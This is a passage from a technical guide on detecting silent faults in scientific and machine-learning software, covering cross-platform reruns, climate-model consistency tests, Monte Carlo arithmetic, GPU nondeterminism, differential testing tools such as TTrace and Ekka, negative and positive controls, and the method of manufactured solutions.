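| Either of these to FreeSurfer 5.0.0 | 8.6–8.9% | 2.7–2.8% |

The figures ignore the direction of each difference. An agent that reran the analysis on the same Mac, or on another Mac with the same system, would have found perfect agreement and learned nothing about the other four rows.

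Changing the computer or operating system mostly added scatter. Some volumes went up and others down, so the average change between Mac and HP was within about 0.1% of zero, and no structure's volume differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Version 5.0.0, by contrast, significantly shifted about half of the 178 volumes, probably because its developers had changed how it corrects uneven brightness and removes the skull from the image.

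Scatter can still matter when it is close in size to the effect being studied. Published differences in cortical thickness between people with schizophrenia and healthy people range from −6.7% to 5.3%, not much larger than some of the differences between computers. Gronenschild and colleagues advise against changing the software version, operating system or type of workstation partway through a study without repeating the whole analysis. Their experiment doesn't show which results were more accurate, because that would require measurements by hand or from tissue.

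In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) looked for the cause. They ran the same programs on two computer clusters with similar Intel processors but different versions of Linux. One cluster had a 2006 version of the system library that programs call for standard functions such as sines and exponentials, and the other had a 2013 version.

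The effect varied greatly from program to program. One that removes the skull from an image gave identical results on both clusters. One that sorts brain tissue into types gave different results for all 150 people, but the differences were tiny. A third program outlines 15 structures deep in the brain, and only 12.7% of its 2,250 outlines were identical. Glatard and colleagues compared outlines with the Dice coefficient,

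D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A and B are the two sets of voxels. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Most values were close to 0.99, but some were as low as 0.59, mainly for small structures.

To find where the results diverged, the researchers recorded millions of calls to the mathematical functions on both clusters and compared the records line by line. In the program that outlines deep structures, the first 43 million calls matched. Then the cosine function, given the same input on both clusters, returned answers that differed in the last binary digit. In another program, the difference came from the sine function, whose two answers for 0.042260922 differed by about 0.000000004.

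Such a small difference can grow because programs contain yes-or-no decisions. If a program rounds a number up to decide how many times to repeat a step, 2.0000000 gives two repetitions and 2.0000002 gives three. Glatard and colleagues found that the two clusters began to call different functions soon after the first discrepancy, and they think such loops are a plausible explanation.

It's debatable whether this is a fault. The library functions were accurate to about the last digit on both clusters, and the analysis code ran as written. But if a harmless change in the last digit can move the outline of a brain structure, the original outline was less certain than it appeared. The cross-platform rerun showed that the method was unstable, and Glatard and colleagues recommend higher-precision arithmetic in the sensitive parts of the code.

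Many programmers avoid such differences by running everything in a container, a package that fixes the versions of the libraries. Glatard and colleagues call containers a workaround. They make results easier to repeat, but a rerun in the same container also repeats any fault in those libraries.

### How climate modellers test a new machine

Climate modellers face a worse version of this problem, because tiny differences grow quickly in a chaotic atmosphere. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), a large American climate model, gives identical output if it starts from the same conditions on the same computing system. On a new supercomputer, rounding differs slightly. After some simulated weeks, the weather on a given day may be completely different, but the long-term climate should be the same.

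Without a formal test, experts may have to inspect the output and judge whether a difference is an error or natural variation, which *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) describes as slow and subjective. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, turned the judgement into a statistical question. Their test measures how much the model varies on a trusted machine and checks whether runs on the new machine fall within that variation. The original version works as follows:

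1. On the trusted machine, run the model 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differ only in their starting temperatures, by amounts *HECT* (2020) puts at around 10⁻¹⁴.
2. For each run, calculate the global average of about 120 quantities, such as cloud cover and humidity.
3. Many of these quantities rise and fall together, so combine them into 50 uncorrelated patterns and record how much each pattern varies across the runs.
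4. Run the model three times on the new machine. A pattern fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the trusted average.
5. Reject the new machine if at least three patterns each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The last rule limits false alarms. Even in a sound run, two or three of the 50 patterns will fail by chance, but the same ones rarely fail twice. The test rejects a sound machine only about 0.5% of the time.

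The US National Center for Atmospheric Research used the test when it moved from its Yellowstone supercomputer to Cheyenne, according to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018). The same paper mentions an investigation in which two large supercomputers gave statistically distinct output. The test has also caught compiler bugs and mistakes in the model's physics. But it doesn't locate them, and the model has millions of lines of code, according to *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model*.

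A later "ultrafast" variant stops after nine time steps, a few hours of simulated weather, because many errors already show by then. *The ensemble consistency test* gives a general procedure for setting it up with other models.

A pass means that the new machine reproduces the old one's results. If the trusted version has a bug, all 151 runs have it too, and a new machine will pass only if it reproduces the bug. The method is also of little use when a change, such as adding a new physical process, is meant to alter the results.

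An agent can use the same idea on a small scale. It can train a model on one type of chip with ten random seeds to measure how much the score normally varies, then check whether runs on another type of chip fall within that range. This is better than guessing a tolerance.

### Imitating a new platform with random rounding

A second platform isn't always available, and it provides only one alternative way of rounding. Monte Carlo arithmetic, a method that the computer scientist Stott Parker developed in the 1990s, provides as many as the user wants on a single machine. It adds a small random error to the numbers in a calculation:

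inexact(x) = x + 2^(e−t) ξ,

where e is the binary exponent of x, which gives its order of magnitude, t is the number of binary digits to trust, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. The error is therefore about as large as ordinary rounding noise. The user runs the program several times and looks at which digits of the result stay the same. An estimate of the number of reliable decimal digits is

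s = −log₁₀(σ/|μ|),

where μ is the average of the results and σ their standard deviation.

Subtraction shows why this is useful. Suppose a program keeps eight decimal digits and subtracts 1.2345670 from 1.2345678. The answer is 0.0000008. If each input can be off by up to half a unit in its last digit, repeated runs give answers between 0.0000007 and 0.0000009. Their standard deviation is about 5% of the average, so s is about 1.3. The inputs had eight digits, but the answer has little more than one significant digit. Neither a single run nor an exact repeat would reveal this.

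In *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (2021), Salari, Chatelain, Kiar and Glatard tested whether random rounding can simulate the effects of an operating system update. They applied it only to the mathematical function library, where Glatard's earlier study had found the discrepancies, and processed brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The random errors produced about as much variation as real operating system updates. The processed images had fewer than 8 reliable binary digits out of 24, or between two and three decimal digits.

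Monte Carlo arithmetic can also help an agent interpret a disagreement between platforms. If a result varies by 1% under random rounding and by 1.2% between two computers, rounding is a good explanation. If the computers differ by 20%, something else is probably wrong. But the method simulates only rounding, so it would not have exposed the fault in the chemistry script, which had nothing to do with arithmetic.

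### Repeatability on graphics processors

Much AI research runs on graphics processors (GPUs), where an identical run on the same machine may give a different answer because some operations add partial sums in an order that varies. PyTorch has a setting that allows only repeatable methods and raises an error if an operation has none. These methods can be slower, but if every operation is repeatable and the inputs, seeds and software are fixed, a rerun on the same machine should match the original exactly, so any difference needs an explanation.

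Language models often give different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero, the setting without random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that the unpredictable order of parallel threads, which programmers commonly blamed, is usually not the cause. The operations a model uses to generate text mostly give identical results when they run again on identical input.

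Running the same request again can give a different answer because the server may process it in a different batch. A batch combines requests from many users, and the server's software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The numbers computed for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

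Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The researchers then rewrote three basic operations so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten operations.

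An agent that gets two different replies from a hosted model hasn't necessarily found a fault, because replies can vary with batch size even when nothing is wrong. The compiler bug that made Claude choose wrong words in 2025 also depended on batch size, so an outside user comparing two replies would have found it hard to tell the bug from ordinary variation.

Different types of GPU can disagree much more. NVIDIA and AMD, the two main makers, build special units for multiplying matrices, but don't fully document how these units round. In *FTTN* (2024), Xinyi Li and colleagues designed a simple matrix multiplication to bring out the differences and ran it on five chips:

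| Chip | Maker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | NVIDIA | 0 |
| A100 | NVIDIA | 0 |
| H100 | NVIDIA | 191.875 |
| MI100 | AMD | 255.875 |
| MI250X | AMD | 0 |

The chips keep different numbers of extra digits while they add, which matters when large numbers nearly cancel. The test is designed to trigger this problem, so ordinary calculations will rarely differ this much. The table also shows that a chip's maker doesn't reliably predict which other chips it will agree with, since the A100 and MI250X agree despite coming from different makers, while two chips from the same maker disagree.

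In *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024), Zahid, Laguna and Le generated more than 600,000 small tests and compared the results on NVIDIA and AMD chips. Some differences came from the makers' mathematical libraries, as in the brain-imaging studies, and others from AMD's tool for converting NVIDIA programs. Moving work to another platform can therefore introduce new faults, so when the results disagree, the new version may be the wrong one.

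### Errors that are the same everywhere

Running the same work on another machine does not reveal a mistake in the method itself. The faulty scoring code in Meta's AIRA2 experiments would return a perfect 0.0 on any computer with the same libraries, and a program that swaps paired X-ray beams would produce the same mirrored protein on a laptop and a supercomputer. The brain-imaging packages with the wrong assumption about noise would also have given matching results across machines, as long as rounding made little difference.

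Rerunning work on a different chip also often misses bugs in shared libraries, because the versions for different chips have much of their code in common. For example, comparing results from a CPU and a GPU would miss nearly all the silent PyTorch bugs that Zhang and colleagues found.

Agreement between platforms is easy to overrate. If an agent reproduces a result on three systems, it has evidence against a few particular causes of error, such as a defective chip or a dependence on file order. If all three runs used the same script and the same downloaded table, comparing their results would not reveal errors in either.

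### What reruns cost

Rerunning work on the same machine mainly takes compute, while a new platform also requires setting up the software and interpreting small differences in the results.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Same machine | As much computing as the original run, but almost no preparation |
| Another machine of the same type | The same, plus access to the machine and copying the data |
| Another platform | The same, plus installing or converting the software and choosing a tolerance |
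| Climate ensemble test | 151 simulated years once, then three for each new machine; far less for the ultrafast variant |
| Monte Carlo arithmetic | Several runs, each usually much slower than normal |
| Repeatable GPU operations | Usually a slower run; about 60% longer in the Thinking Machines test |

Repeated runs quickly use up computer time. Gronenschild and colleagues used about 300 days of it for 30 scans. In the slower of Amazon's two research systems, one experiment could take most of a day, and repeating every experiment would have halved the number of ideas the agents could try. Tracing the cause of a difference can take even more resources than finding it. Glatard and colleagues had to limit their recordings to a few hours per task because the files became so large.

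An agent can avoid most of the work of a full rerun by repeating only a small part, though it may then miss a fault that affects only some inputs. In one of Glatard's tests on scans of brain activity, changing the operating system changed the results for 12 of 37 people. Rerunning the analysis for one randomly chosen person would have revealed the difference 32% of the time, and for five people, 88% of the time.

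## How does comparing two implementations expose a fault?

Rerunning a program on another platform changes the software beneath it but not the program itself. Differential testing instead compares the program with a second one that does the same task.

Suppose an agent calculates the variance of 2, 4 and 6 with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and gets 2.67. It then repeats the calculation with another library, pandas, and gets 4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 8 in both cases. By default, NumPy divides this sum by the number of values, 3, while pandas divides it by one less, 2, which is the usual choice when the values are a sample from a larger population. Neither library has a bug, but the agent's first result was wrong if it wanted the variance for a sample.

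### Random programs for compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital tested C compilers against each other. Their system generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared what they printed. This used a lot of computer time but saved human effort, because nobody had to work out what a random program should print.

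A typical test program was 500 or 600 lines of meaningless code, which is tedious to read when looking for a bug, so the system also shrank its tests. It made a small edit, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, ran the compilers again, and kept the edit if they still disagreed. It repeated 23 kinds of edit, often over 10,000 or more compilations, until the test was a few lines long. An agent can make a disagreement between two analysis programs much easier to settle by shrinking the dataset in the same way, deleting rows for as long as the programs still disagree.

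Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, extended the idea with Csmith, a more careful generator of random programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

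With three or more compilers, a tester can compare their outputs and suspect any compiler in the minority. This worked well for Csmith because no two unrelated compilers ever gave the same wrong output, although an earlier experiment had found many correlated failures among separately written programs. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers differ enough internally to have different bugs, but acknowledge that they would not have detected a wrong output that every compiler shared.

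Csmith also avoids two problems that most scientific software has. It doesn't write programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, which two correct compilers may treat differently. Its programs also contained no floating-point numbers, so there was no rounding noise and any difference in the output meant a bug. McKeeman's system used floating-point numbers but printed only a few significant digits. This hides most rounding noise, but 1.2499 and 1.2501 still print as 1.2 and 1.3 when rounded to two digits.

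### Finding where two programs diverge

For a longer analysis, a comparison has four steps:

1. Give both programs the same input, including the settings, the random seed and, for a neural network, the starting weights.
2. Align the outputs, so that each value is next to its counterpart in the same order, units and shape.
3. Set a tolerance and ignore any smaller differences.
4. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, compare the intermediate results and look for the first step at which the programs diverge.

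The table shows a hypothetical example, in which two programs calculate the average blood pressure of the same patients.

| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient file | 10,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
| Drop incomplete records | 8,214 rows | 8,214 rows |
| Attach the medication file | 9,630 rows | 8,214 rows |
| Calculate the average | 131.8 | 128.4 |

The two averages show only that something is wrong. The row counts show that the programs diverge when they attach the medication file. Program A has probably duplicated the patients who take several medicines, as happened in the retracted study of blood pressure guidelines.

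Comparing totals can also hide disagreements. Two programs that each classify 90 of 100 galaxies correctly have the same score, but the programs may disagree about as many as 20 galaxies. *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (Coleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares individual runs in pairs.

Coleman and colleagues were testing GAMESS, a quantum chemistry program whose core is decades-old Fortran. An AI agent had rewritten some of its low-level calculations in modern Fortran, with the program's standard tests checking each change. Those tests cover normal operation, so the researchers wanted to know whether the new code also behaved like the old code when something went wrong, such as a chip returning a bad number. They introduced the same error at the same point in both versions and let each continue. In all 200 pairs of runs,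 the two versions had the same kind of outcome, took the same number of iterations and reached the same final energy.

The number of iterations matters because GAMESS finds a molecule's energy by repeatedly improving an estimate, which tends to correct small errors. Two versions could therefore reach the same energy even if one handled the error worse and needed more iterations.

Coleman and colleagues also had to make sure that they were testing the new code. GAMESS normally does the rewritten calculations once, before the repeated part begins, so an error introduced later would never have reached them. The researchers therefore chose settings that repeat these calculations in every round and run all of them through the new code. Otherwise, the two versions could have agreed simply because no error had reached the new code.

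A program can also use different settings from the ones the tester requested. When the researchers turned off the methods that speed up GAMESS's search for a solution, the program turned one back on for the larger of two test molecules but not for the smaller. They found this by comparing the settings they had requested with those GAMESS reported using. An agent can easily make the same check before it compares two programs.

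### Measuring the noise to set a tolerance

The two versions of GAMESS matched exactly, but most pairs of programs don't, so the tester has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to set this limit for AI training.

Large language models are trained on many graphics processors at once. The software splits the model and the data between the processors and combines the partial results, which can go wrong in many ways. A program that trains the same model on a single processor is much simpler, so it makes a good reference implementation. But splitting the work changes the order of additions, so rounding will cause small differences between the two programs' results even when both are correct.

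Developers commonly compare the loss of the two training runs and worry if the gap exceeds a few percent, but a fault can take a long time to produce a gap that large. In one bug, the software used wrong entries from the table that turns tokens into numbers, but only when it split the model across processors. The gap in loss took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to reach 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, after one iteration.

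It was faster because it compares the output of each part of the model, and the gradients, instead of waiting for an error to affect the loss. The relative difference between two sets of numbers A and B is

d(A, B) = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A.

A single fixed tolerance for d would not work well. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and different parts of a model may use different number formats. TTrace instead measures how sensitive each part of the model is to rounding:

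1. It runs the reference program on some input and records the intermediate values.
2. It runs the reference again after changing the input at random by about machine epsilon.
3. It calculates d between these two runs for every intermediate value and bases the tolerance for that value on the result.
4. It runs the multi-processor program on the original input, with the same starting weights, and flags every value that differs from the reference by more than its tolerance.

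Suppose the tiny change to the input moves the output of layer 10 by 1% and the output of layer 100 by 3%. If the multi-processor program differs from the reference by 2% at layer 100, rounding is enough to explain the difference. A 2% difference at layer 10 is suspicious because it is twice what the tiny change caused there.

This method works only if the model doesn't amplify small changes too much. Otherwise, rounding alone could produce huge differences in the later layers and hide any bug. Jiang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the expected difference in a model's output grows roughly in proportion to

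L × ε,

where L is the number of layers and ε is machine epsilon. Their guarantee for gradients is weaker. It grows in proportion to Cⁿ × ε, where n is the number of layers that the gradient has passed back through and C is a constant close to 1. How close matters a great deal. Over 100 layers, a C of 1.01 multiplies the error by 2.7, and a C of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. In practice the errors stayed small. In models with up to 128 layers, they were no more than a small multiple of machine epsilon.

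The paper plots the errors from two bugs, both about 100 times machine epsilon. A tester could have caught errors that large without choosing the tolerance very carefully, but a bug with a much smaller effect might be mistaken for noise.

A flagged value may be far from the fault, because one faulty layer passes wrong numbers to all the layers after it. To find the source, TTrace can overwrite the input of every part of the model with the same values in both programs. Errors from earlier parts then no longer carry over, so only a part that miscalculates gives different output.

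In the bug with the wrong table entries, the error was largest in the first few layers and then shrank as it passed through the later, correct layers. Programmers often look for the start of a problem by comparing values at the halfway point, then searching the second half if they agree and the first half if they don't. If the error has faded by the halfway point, the values may agree there, and the programmer will search the wrong half.

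Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training software, and a related library, and TTrace detected all of them. In one, the software failed to update the model's parameters during training. TTrace also found three new bugs that produced wrong gradients, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

The method needs fewer than ten lines of extra code, plus a description of how the software should split the model. Its main limitation is that the reference has to fit on one processor. Developers of very large models therefore have to test a smaller version, which can miss a bug that appears only at full size. Checking one iteration also can't reveal a fault that starts later, such as the PyTorch compiler bug that gave four correct results before the first wrong one.

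### Agents that compare programs

TTrace relies on the two programs giving the same names to corresponding parts. *Ekka* uses AI agents to compare programs whose parts have different names and boundaries. It diagnoses silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running trained language models quickly. It usually compares them with Hugging Face Transformers, a simpler library that runs the same models.

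The 70 error reports that the Ekka team studied came from vLLM and SGLang, and developers had resolved all of them. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests. Apart from the rounding problems, the causes were fairly evenly spread:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving engine, which schedules and manages requests | 30.6% |
| The program's version of the model, including its settings | 25.5% |
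| Low-level routines for the chip | 24.5% |
| Unstable rounding alone | 19.4% |

In about half the cases, developers compared the program by hand with another one to find the cause. This is slow because the intermediate values rarely correspond.

One of the errors made Google's Gemma 3 model score nearly 30% lower on a standard test when it ran in vLLM. In an example about a sandwich order, the Transformers version correctly added $15, $3 and $2 to get $20, then included the delivery fee and tip for a total of $29. The vLLM version found the same three prices but added "15 + 15 + 15" and reported a total of $100. vLLM gave no error message, and developers spent months pursuing the wrong explanations. The cause was a setting called a sliding window, which lets a layer look only at nearby tokens. Gemma 3 should use it in some layers, but vLLM applied it to all of them.

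Ekka looks for such causes in three stages. In the first, an agent works out which parts of the two programs correspond. It receives a compact outline of each model, with repeated layers grouped together, and can look up the code behind any name, which it often needs to do because names can be misleading. For example, both programs have a part called RotaryEmbedding, which handles word positions, but in Transformers it calculates a rotation and in vLLM it applies one. Ordinary code checks that every part in the agent's list exists, and the agent must give a reason for any part it leaves unmatched.

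In the second stage, the agent writes code to align the values. For example, an attention layer needs three tables of numbers: queries, keys and values. In one model, Transformers calculates these separately, with 1,024, 512 and 512 columns, while vLLM calculates a single table with 2,048. The agent's code joins the three tables side by side so that each number lines up with its counterpart in vLLM's table. A checker rejects the code if the results have different shapes. It can't detect swapped columns of the same size, so the agent also has tools that compare sums and look for matching numbers.

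The third stage compares the aligned values. Ekka runs the reference twice, once in the usual low-precision format and once in full precision, and calculates an error ratio for each part of the model:

R = ‖T − F‖ / ‖L − F‖,

where T is the output of the program under test, L is the reference's low-precision output and F is its full-precision output. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) The denominator shows how much error low precision causes in the reference, and the numerator shows how far the tested program is from the full-precision result.

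Suppose the low-precision reference is 0.010 away from the full-precision result. If the tested program is 0.011 away, the ratio is 1.1, and the difference is probably noise. If the program is 0.080 away, the ratio is 8, which points to a fault.

Ekka uses 1.5 as the limit. In tests on correct pairs of programs, at least 99% of the ratios were below 1.41. In nine cases with a known fault, the faulty part had a ratio between 3.13 and about 1,094, and in the Gemma 3 case it was 17. A larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a worse fault. The lowest of the nine ratios came from a different Gemma 3 bug in SGLang that made the model produce garbage.

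An agent then looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high. A single high value usually means the alignment went wrong at that point, whereas a real fault also affects the parts that follow.

The main test used 17 real errors. Ekka could name up to three suspects per attempt, and its list included the faulty part in 80% of first attempts. Within five attempts it succeeded in 88% of cases, or 15 of the 17. On nine of the errors, the team also compared it with two general coding agents, using two Claude models:

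| System | First-attempt success with Sonnet 4.5 | First-attempt success with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 84% | 67% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60% | 31% |
| OpenCode | 48% | 27% |

Ekka did better with the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, than the general agents did with the stronger one, Sonnet 4.5. Both general agents had the code, the bug report and a script that reproduced the problem, so the difference probably came from Ekka's procedure. With Haiku 4.5, the general agents often drifted into irrelevant code or superficial differences. Alignment needed the most support, and without its helper tools and a library of worked examples, Ekka's first-attempt success with Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84% to 39%.

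Ekka's diagnoses cost about $30 each on average. It also diagnosed four unresolved errors in vLLM and SGLang, all of which the developers confirmed. One was a wrong formula in a step that rescales numbers, which had caused SGLang to produce images with garbled text.

The 80% applies to a fairly favourable set of errors. Only 36 of the 70 resolved errors were in the parts of the software that Ekka examines, and the team tested it on 12 of those, plus five newer ones. Most of the 24 left out needed other hardware, a very large model or an unsupported feature. Ekka also needs the two programs to diverge in the same way each time, so it isn't well suited to timing problems, faulty chips or intermittent bugs like the one that made Claude choose wrong words.

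### Using language models to write the tests

TTrace and Ekka can investigate a particular model, but finding unknown bugs in a library also requires inputs that trigger them. Zhang and colleagues generate such inputs with TransFuzz, the tool that found the 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. It assumes that functions with similar purposes tend to have similar bugs, and works as follows:

1. A language model reads the report of an old bug and the developers' fix. It extracts the function involved, the conditions that triggered the bug and the sign that something was wrong.
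2. The tool looks for other functions with similar purposes.
3. A language model writes a test for each one, with conditions and an oracle adapted to that function.
4. If the test reports a bug, a language model checks whether the test itself makes sense.

The last step is necessary because a test that is valid for one function can be invalid for another. One old bug made a × b differ from b × a after compilation. The tool adapted the test for this bug to a function that calculates the remainder of a division, and reported a bug there too. But order should affect a remainder, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3, so the check discarded the report.

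TransFuzz used 7,466 old PyTorch reports to write 35,909 test programs, with language model costs totaling $89. Even after the final check, 28.58% of the silent bugs it reported were false alarms.

One false alarm misled PyTorch's developers too. They gave high priority to a report that a function produced different gradients when compiled than when run normally. After several rounds of discussion, they concluded that the compiler's optimisations caused the difference and that it was acceptable. If experts on the library need that long to tell noise from a bug, an agent will probably have to leave some disagreements unresolved.

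Detecting most of the 31 silent bugs required a more specific oracle than a simple comparison. Only three belonged to types that involve a mismatch between two ways of running the same code. The others included 14 functions that didn't work as expected, seven misleading messages and four wrong outputs.

AlignGuard applies a similar idea to PyTorch's compiler. It found 23 bugs, and developers had fixed ten of them by the time *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* appeared.

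### What the comparison can't settle

When two programs disagree, the fault may be in the reference program. Most of the bugs McKeeman reports were in the compilers Digital used for comparison, not in its own. An agent that changes its code until it matches the reference may therefore replace a correct result with a wrong one. A third program can help identify which one is wrong, and so can shrinking the input until the correct answer is obvious.

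Sometimes the aim is only to preserve what an older program does. Coleman and colleagues checked whether the new version behaved like the original GAMESS code, without assuming that the original behaved well. Their wider tests found that the original could hang when it ran on several processors. A faithful rewrite would have kept this fault, which a one-line change removed.

Two programs can also agree because they share the faulty part. Both versions of GAMESS used the same surrounding code, so a mistake there would have affected both. Ekka has the same weakness because vLLM and Transformers are both built on PyTorch. If a PyTorch bug changes their results in the same way, the error ratio stays close to 1. Before relying on a comparison, an agent should list the libraries each program uses. If it suspects a particular routine, it needs a second program that doesn't use that routine.

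Legitimate differences between implementations are mostly a problem because each one takes time to explain. Two statistics packages, for example, may treat missing values differently or use different default settings. It's usually better to make the settings match first and then measure the remaining noise, as TTrace does, than to raise the tolerance until the alarms stop, because a higher tolerance also hides small faults.

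A comparison covers only the inputs that someone tries. *FM-Agent* (2026) examined large programs written by coding agents, each with 11,000 to 143,000 lines of code. Their developers had already used differential checks, several other kinds of test and code review by multiple agents. FM-Agent still found 522 new bugs. It uses language models to reason about what each function should do, then writes tests to confirm suspected bugs. Some of the bugs could crash the program, and others could make it return incorrect query results.

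## How can an agent test a tool when there is nothing to compare it with?

An agent often has no second program to check its tool against. An agent that has just written a script for a new kind of analysis has only that script, and many scientific databases have a single interface. But the agent may still know something about the answer, such as the correct output for one easy input, how the output should change when the input changes, or which outputs are impossible.

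### Known answers and controls

The simplest check is a known-answer test on an input that the agent can work out by hand. Take the scoring function from Meta's AIRA2 experiments, which returned a perfect log-loss of 0.0 for any predictions. A model with no information about a question that has C possible outcomes should give each a probability of 1/C, so its log-loss is

−ln(1/C) = ln C.

For three outcomes, this is about 1.10. If the agent had tried its function on equal probabilities, it would have got 0.0 and could have found the fault before the search began.

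An agent can use the same number to check a neural network, because an untrained classifier's first loss should also be close to ln C. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) includes this test in a set of 18 quick checks for PyTorch models. The test can wrongly suggest a fault. In two families of standard image models, the first loss was two to six times ln C because the default starting weights make the untrained model overconfident.

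Inputs with known answers tend to be small and simple, and many faults don't affect them. For example, a query that matches 40 records can't reveal that a database returns at most 1,000. A better test resembles the real work, such as a query for a large category whose total is listed on the database's website.

Controls apply the same idea to a whole experiment. In a negative control there is nothing to find, so any finding is false. In a positive control the agent plants an effect and checks that the analysis finds it.

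A common negative control in machine learning is to shuffle the labels. Suppose an agent has measurements of 5,000 genes in 60 patients, half of whom have a disease. It picks the 20 genes that differ most between the sick and the healthy, trains a classifier on 40 of the patients and tests it on the other 20. The accuracy is high. The agent then assigns the diagnoses to patients at random and repeats every step, including picking the genes. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, but it will probably stay well above that, because the agent used all 60 patients to pick the genes. Some of the 5,000 genes will match any set of labels by chance, and the ones it picks will match in the test patients too.

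The details matter:

- The agent has to shuffle before the first step that uses the labels. If it shuffles after picking the genes, accuracy drops to chance and the mistake stays hidden.
- One shuffle isn't enough. With 20 test patients, pure guessing gets at least 13 right about 13% of the time.
- Chance isn't always 50%. If 90% of the patients are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time.

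Shuffling also misses some leaks. If one column of the table lists a drug that only patients with the disease receive, that column reveals the diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks this link, so accuracy falls to chance and the experiment passes.

As a positive control, an agent studying blood pressure could add 5 units to the readings of a random half of the patients and check that the analysis finds a difference of about 5 between the two halves. If the difference is near zero, some step is losing the effect, and the agent could not trust a later finding of "no effect".

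With neural networks, the usual positive control is to train the model on one small batch until it memorises the batch. Passing is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a network can memorise a batch even if it ignores half of its input. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models, and this control alone detected 22% of the planted bugs.

Controls are most convincing when they use real data, because simulated data can share the software's false assumptions. *Cluster failure*, for example, used resting brain scans.

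### Manufactured solutions for equation solvers

Much of physics and engineering depends on programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary in space and time. These programs usually divide space into a grid and calculate approximate values at its points. For most practical problems, nobody knows the exact solution.

The method of manufactured solutions works backwards. The tester picks a solution, then calculates which input would produce it. For example, suppose a heater warms a metal bar that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, and ice keeps both ends at temperature 0. Once the temperature u has settled, it satisfies

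−u″(x) = f(x),

where f is the heating at each point, in suitable units, and u″ is the second derivative of u. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a solution that is 0 at both ends, such as u = sin(πx).
2. Put it into the equation to find the heating that would produce it, f = π² sin(πx).
3. Give the program this heating and the end temperatures, and compare its answer with sin(πx).
4. Halve the distance between grid points and repeat.

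A method is second-order if its error is proportional to h², where h is the grid spacing, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four. The table shows the error at the middle of the bar, where the true temperature is 1, for a correct second-order program and for one with an off-by-one mistake. The mistake puts the cold right-hand end of the bar one grid point too early.

| Grid spacing | Error of the correct program | Error of the faulty program |
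|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.165 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.080 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.040 |

The faulty program's error only halves each time. It does shrink towards zero, so someone who checked only that finer grids give better answers would have accepted the program. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, gives a formula for the order that a program actually achieves:

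p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(r),

where E₂ is the error on the coarser grid, E₁ is the error on the finer one, and r is the ratio of the two spacings. From the first two rows, p is about 2 for the correct program and about 1 for the faulty one. The same test works for steps in time, as the tutorial for MOOSE (2024), a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory, shows.

The chosen solution doesn't have to be physically realistic. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, uses one invented wave, A + sin(x − Ct), to test programs for two different equations. But the solution must involve every term of the equation. If the tester had chosen a straight line for the bar, u″ would have been zero, and a program that multiplied u″ by the wrong number would have passed. Well-known exact solutions often have this weakness. Roy's example is a fluid between two plates,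 one of them moving. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, so the diffusion term is zero.

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) describes a blind test of the method. Knupp secretly put mistakes into a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then looked for them. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one with no mistake and several with problems outside the solver, such as a wrong time step. Salari detected all ten mistakes that would have affected the accuracy of the solution, as well as several less serious ones. Several others went undetected, as expected, because they did not change the order of the error. For example, the method can't detect a mistake that only makes the solver slower to reach the right answer.

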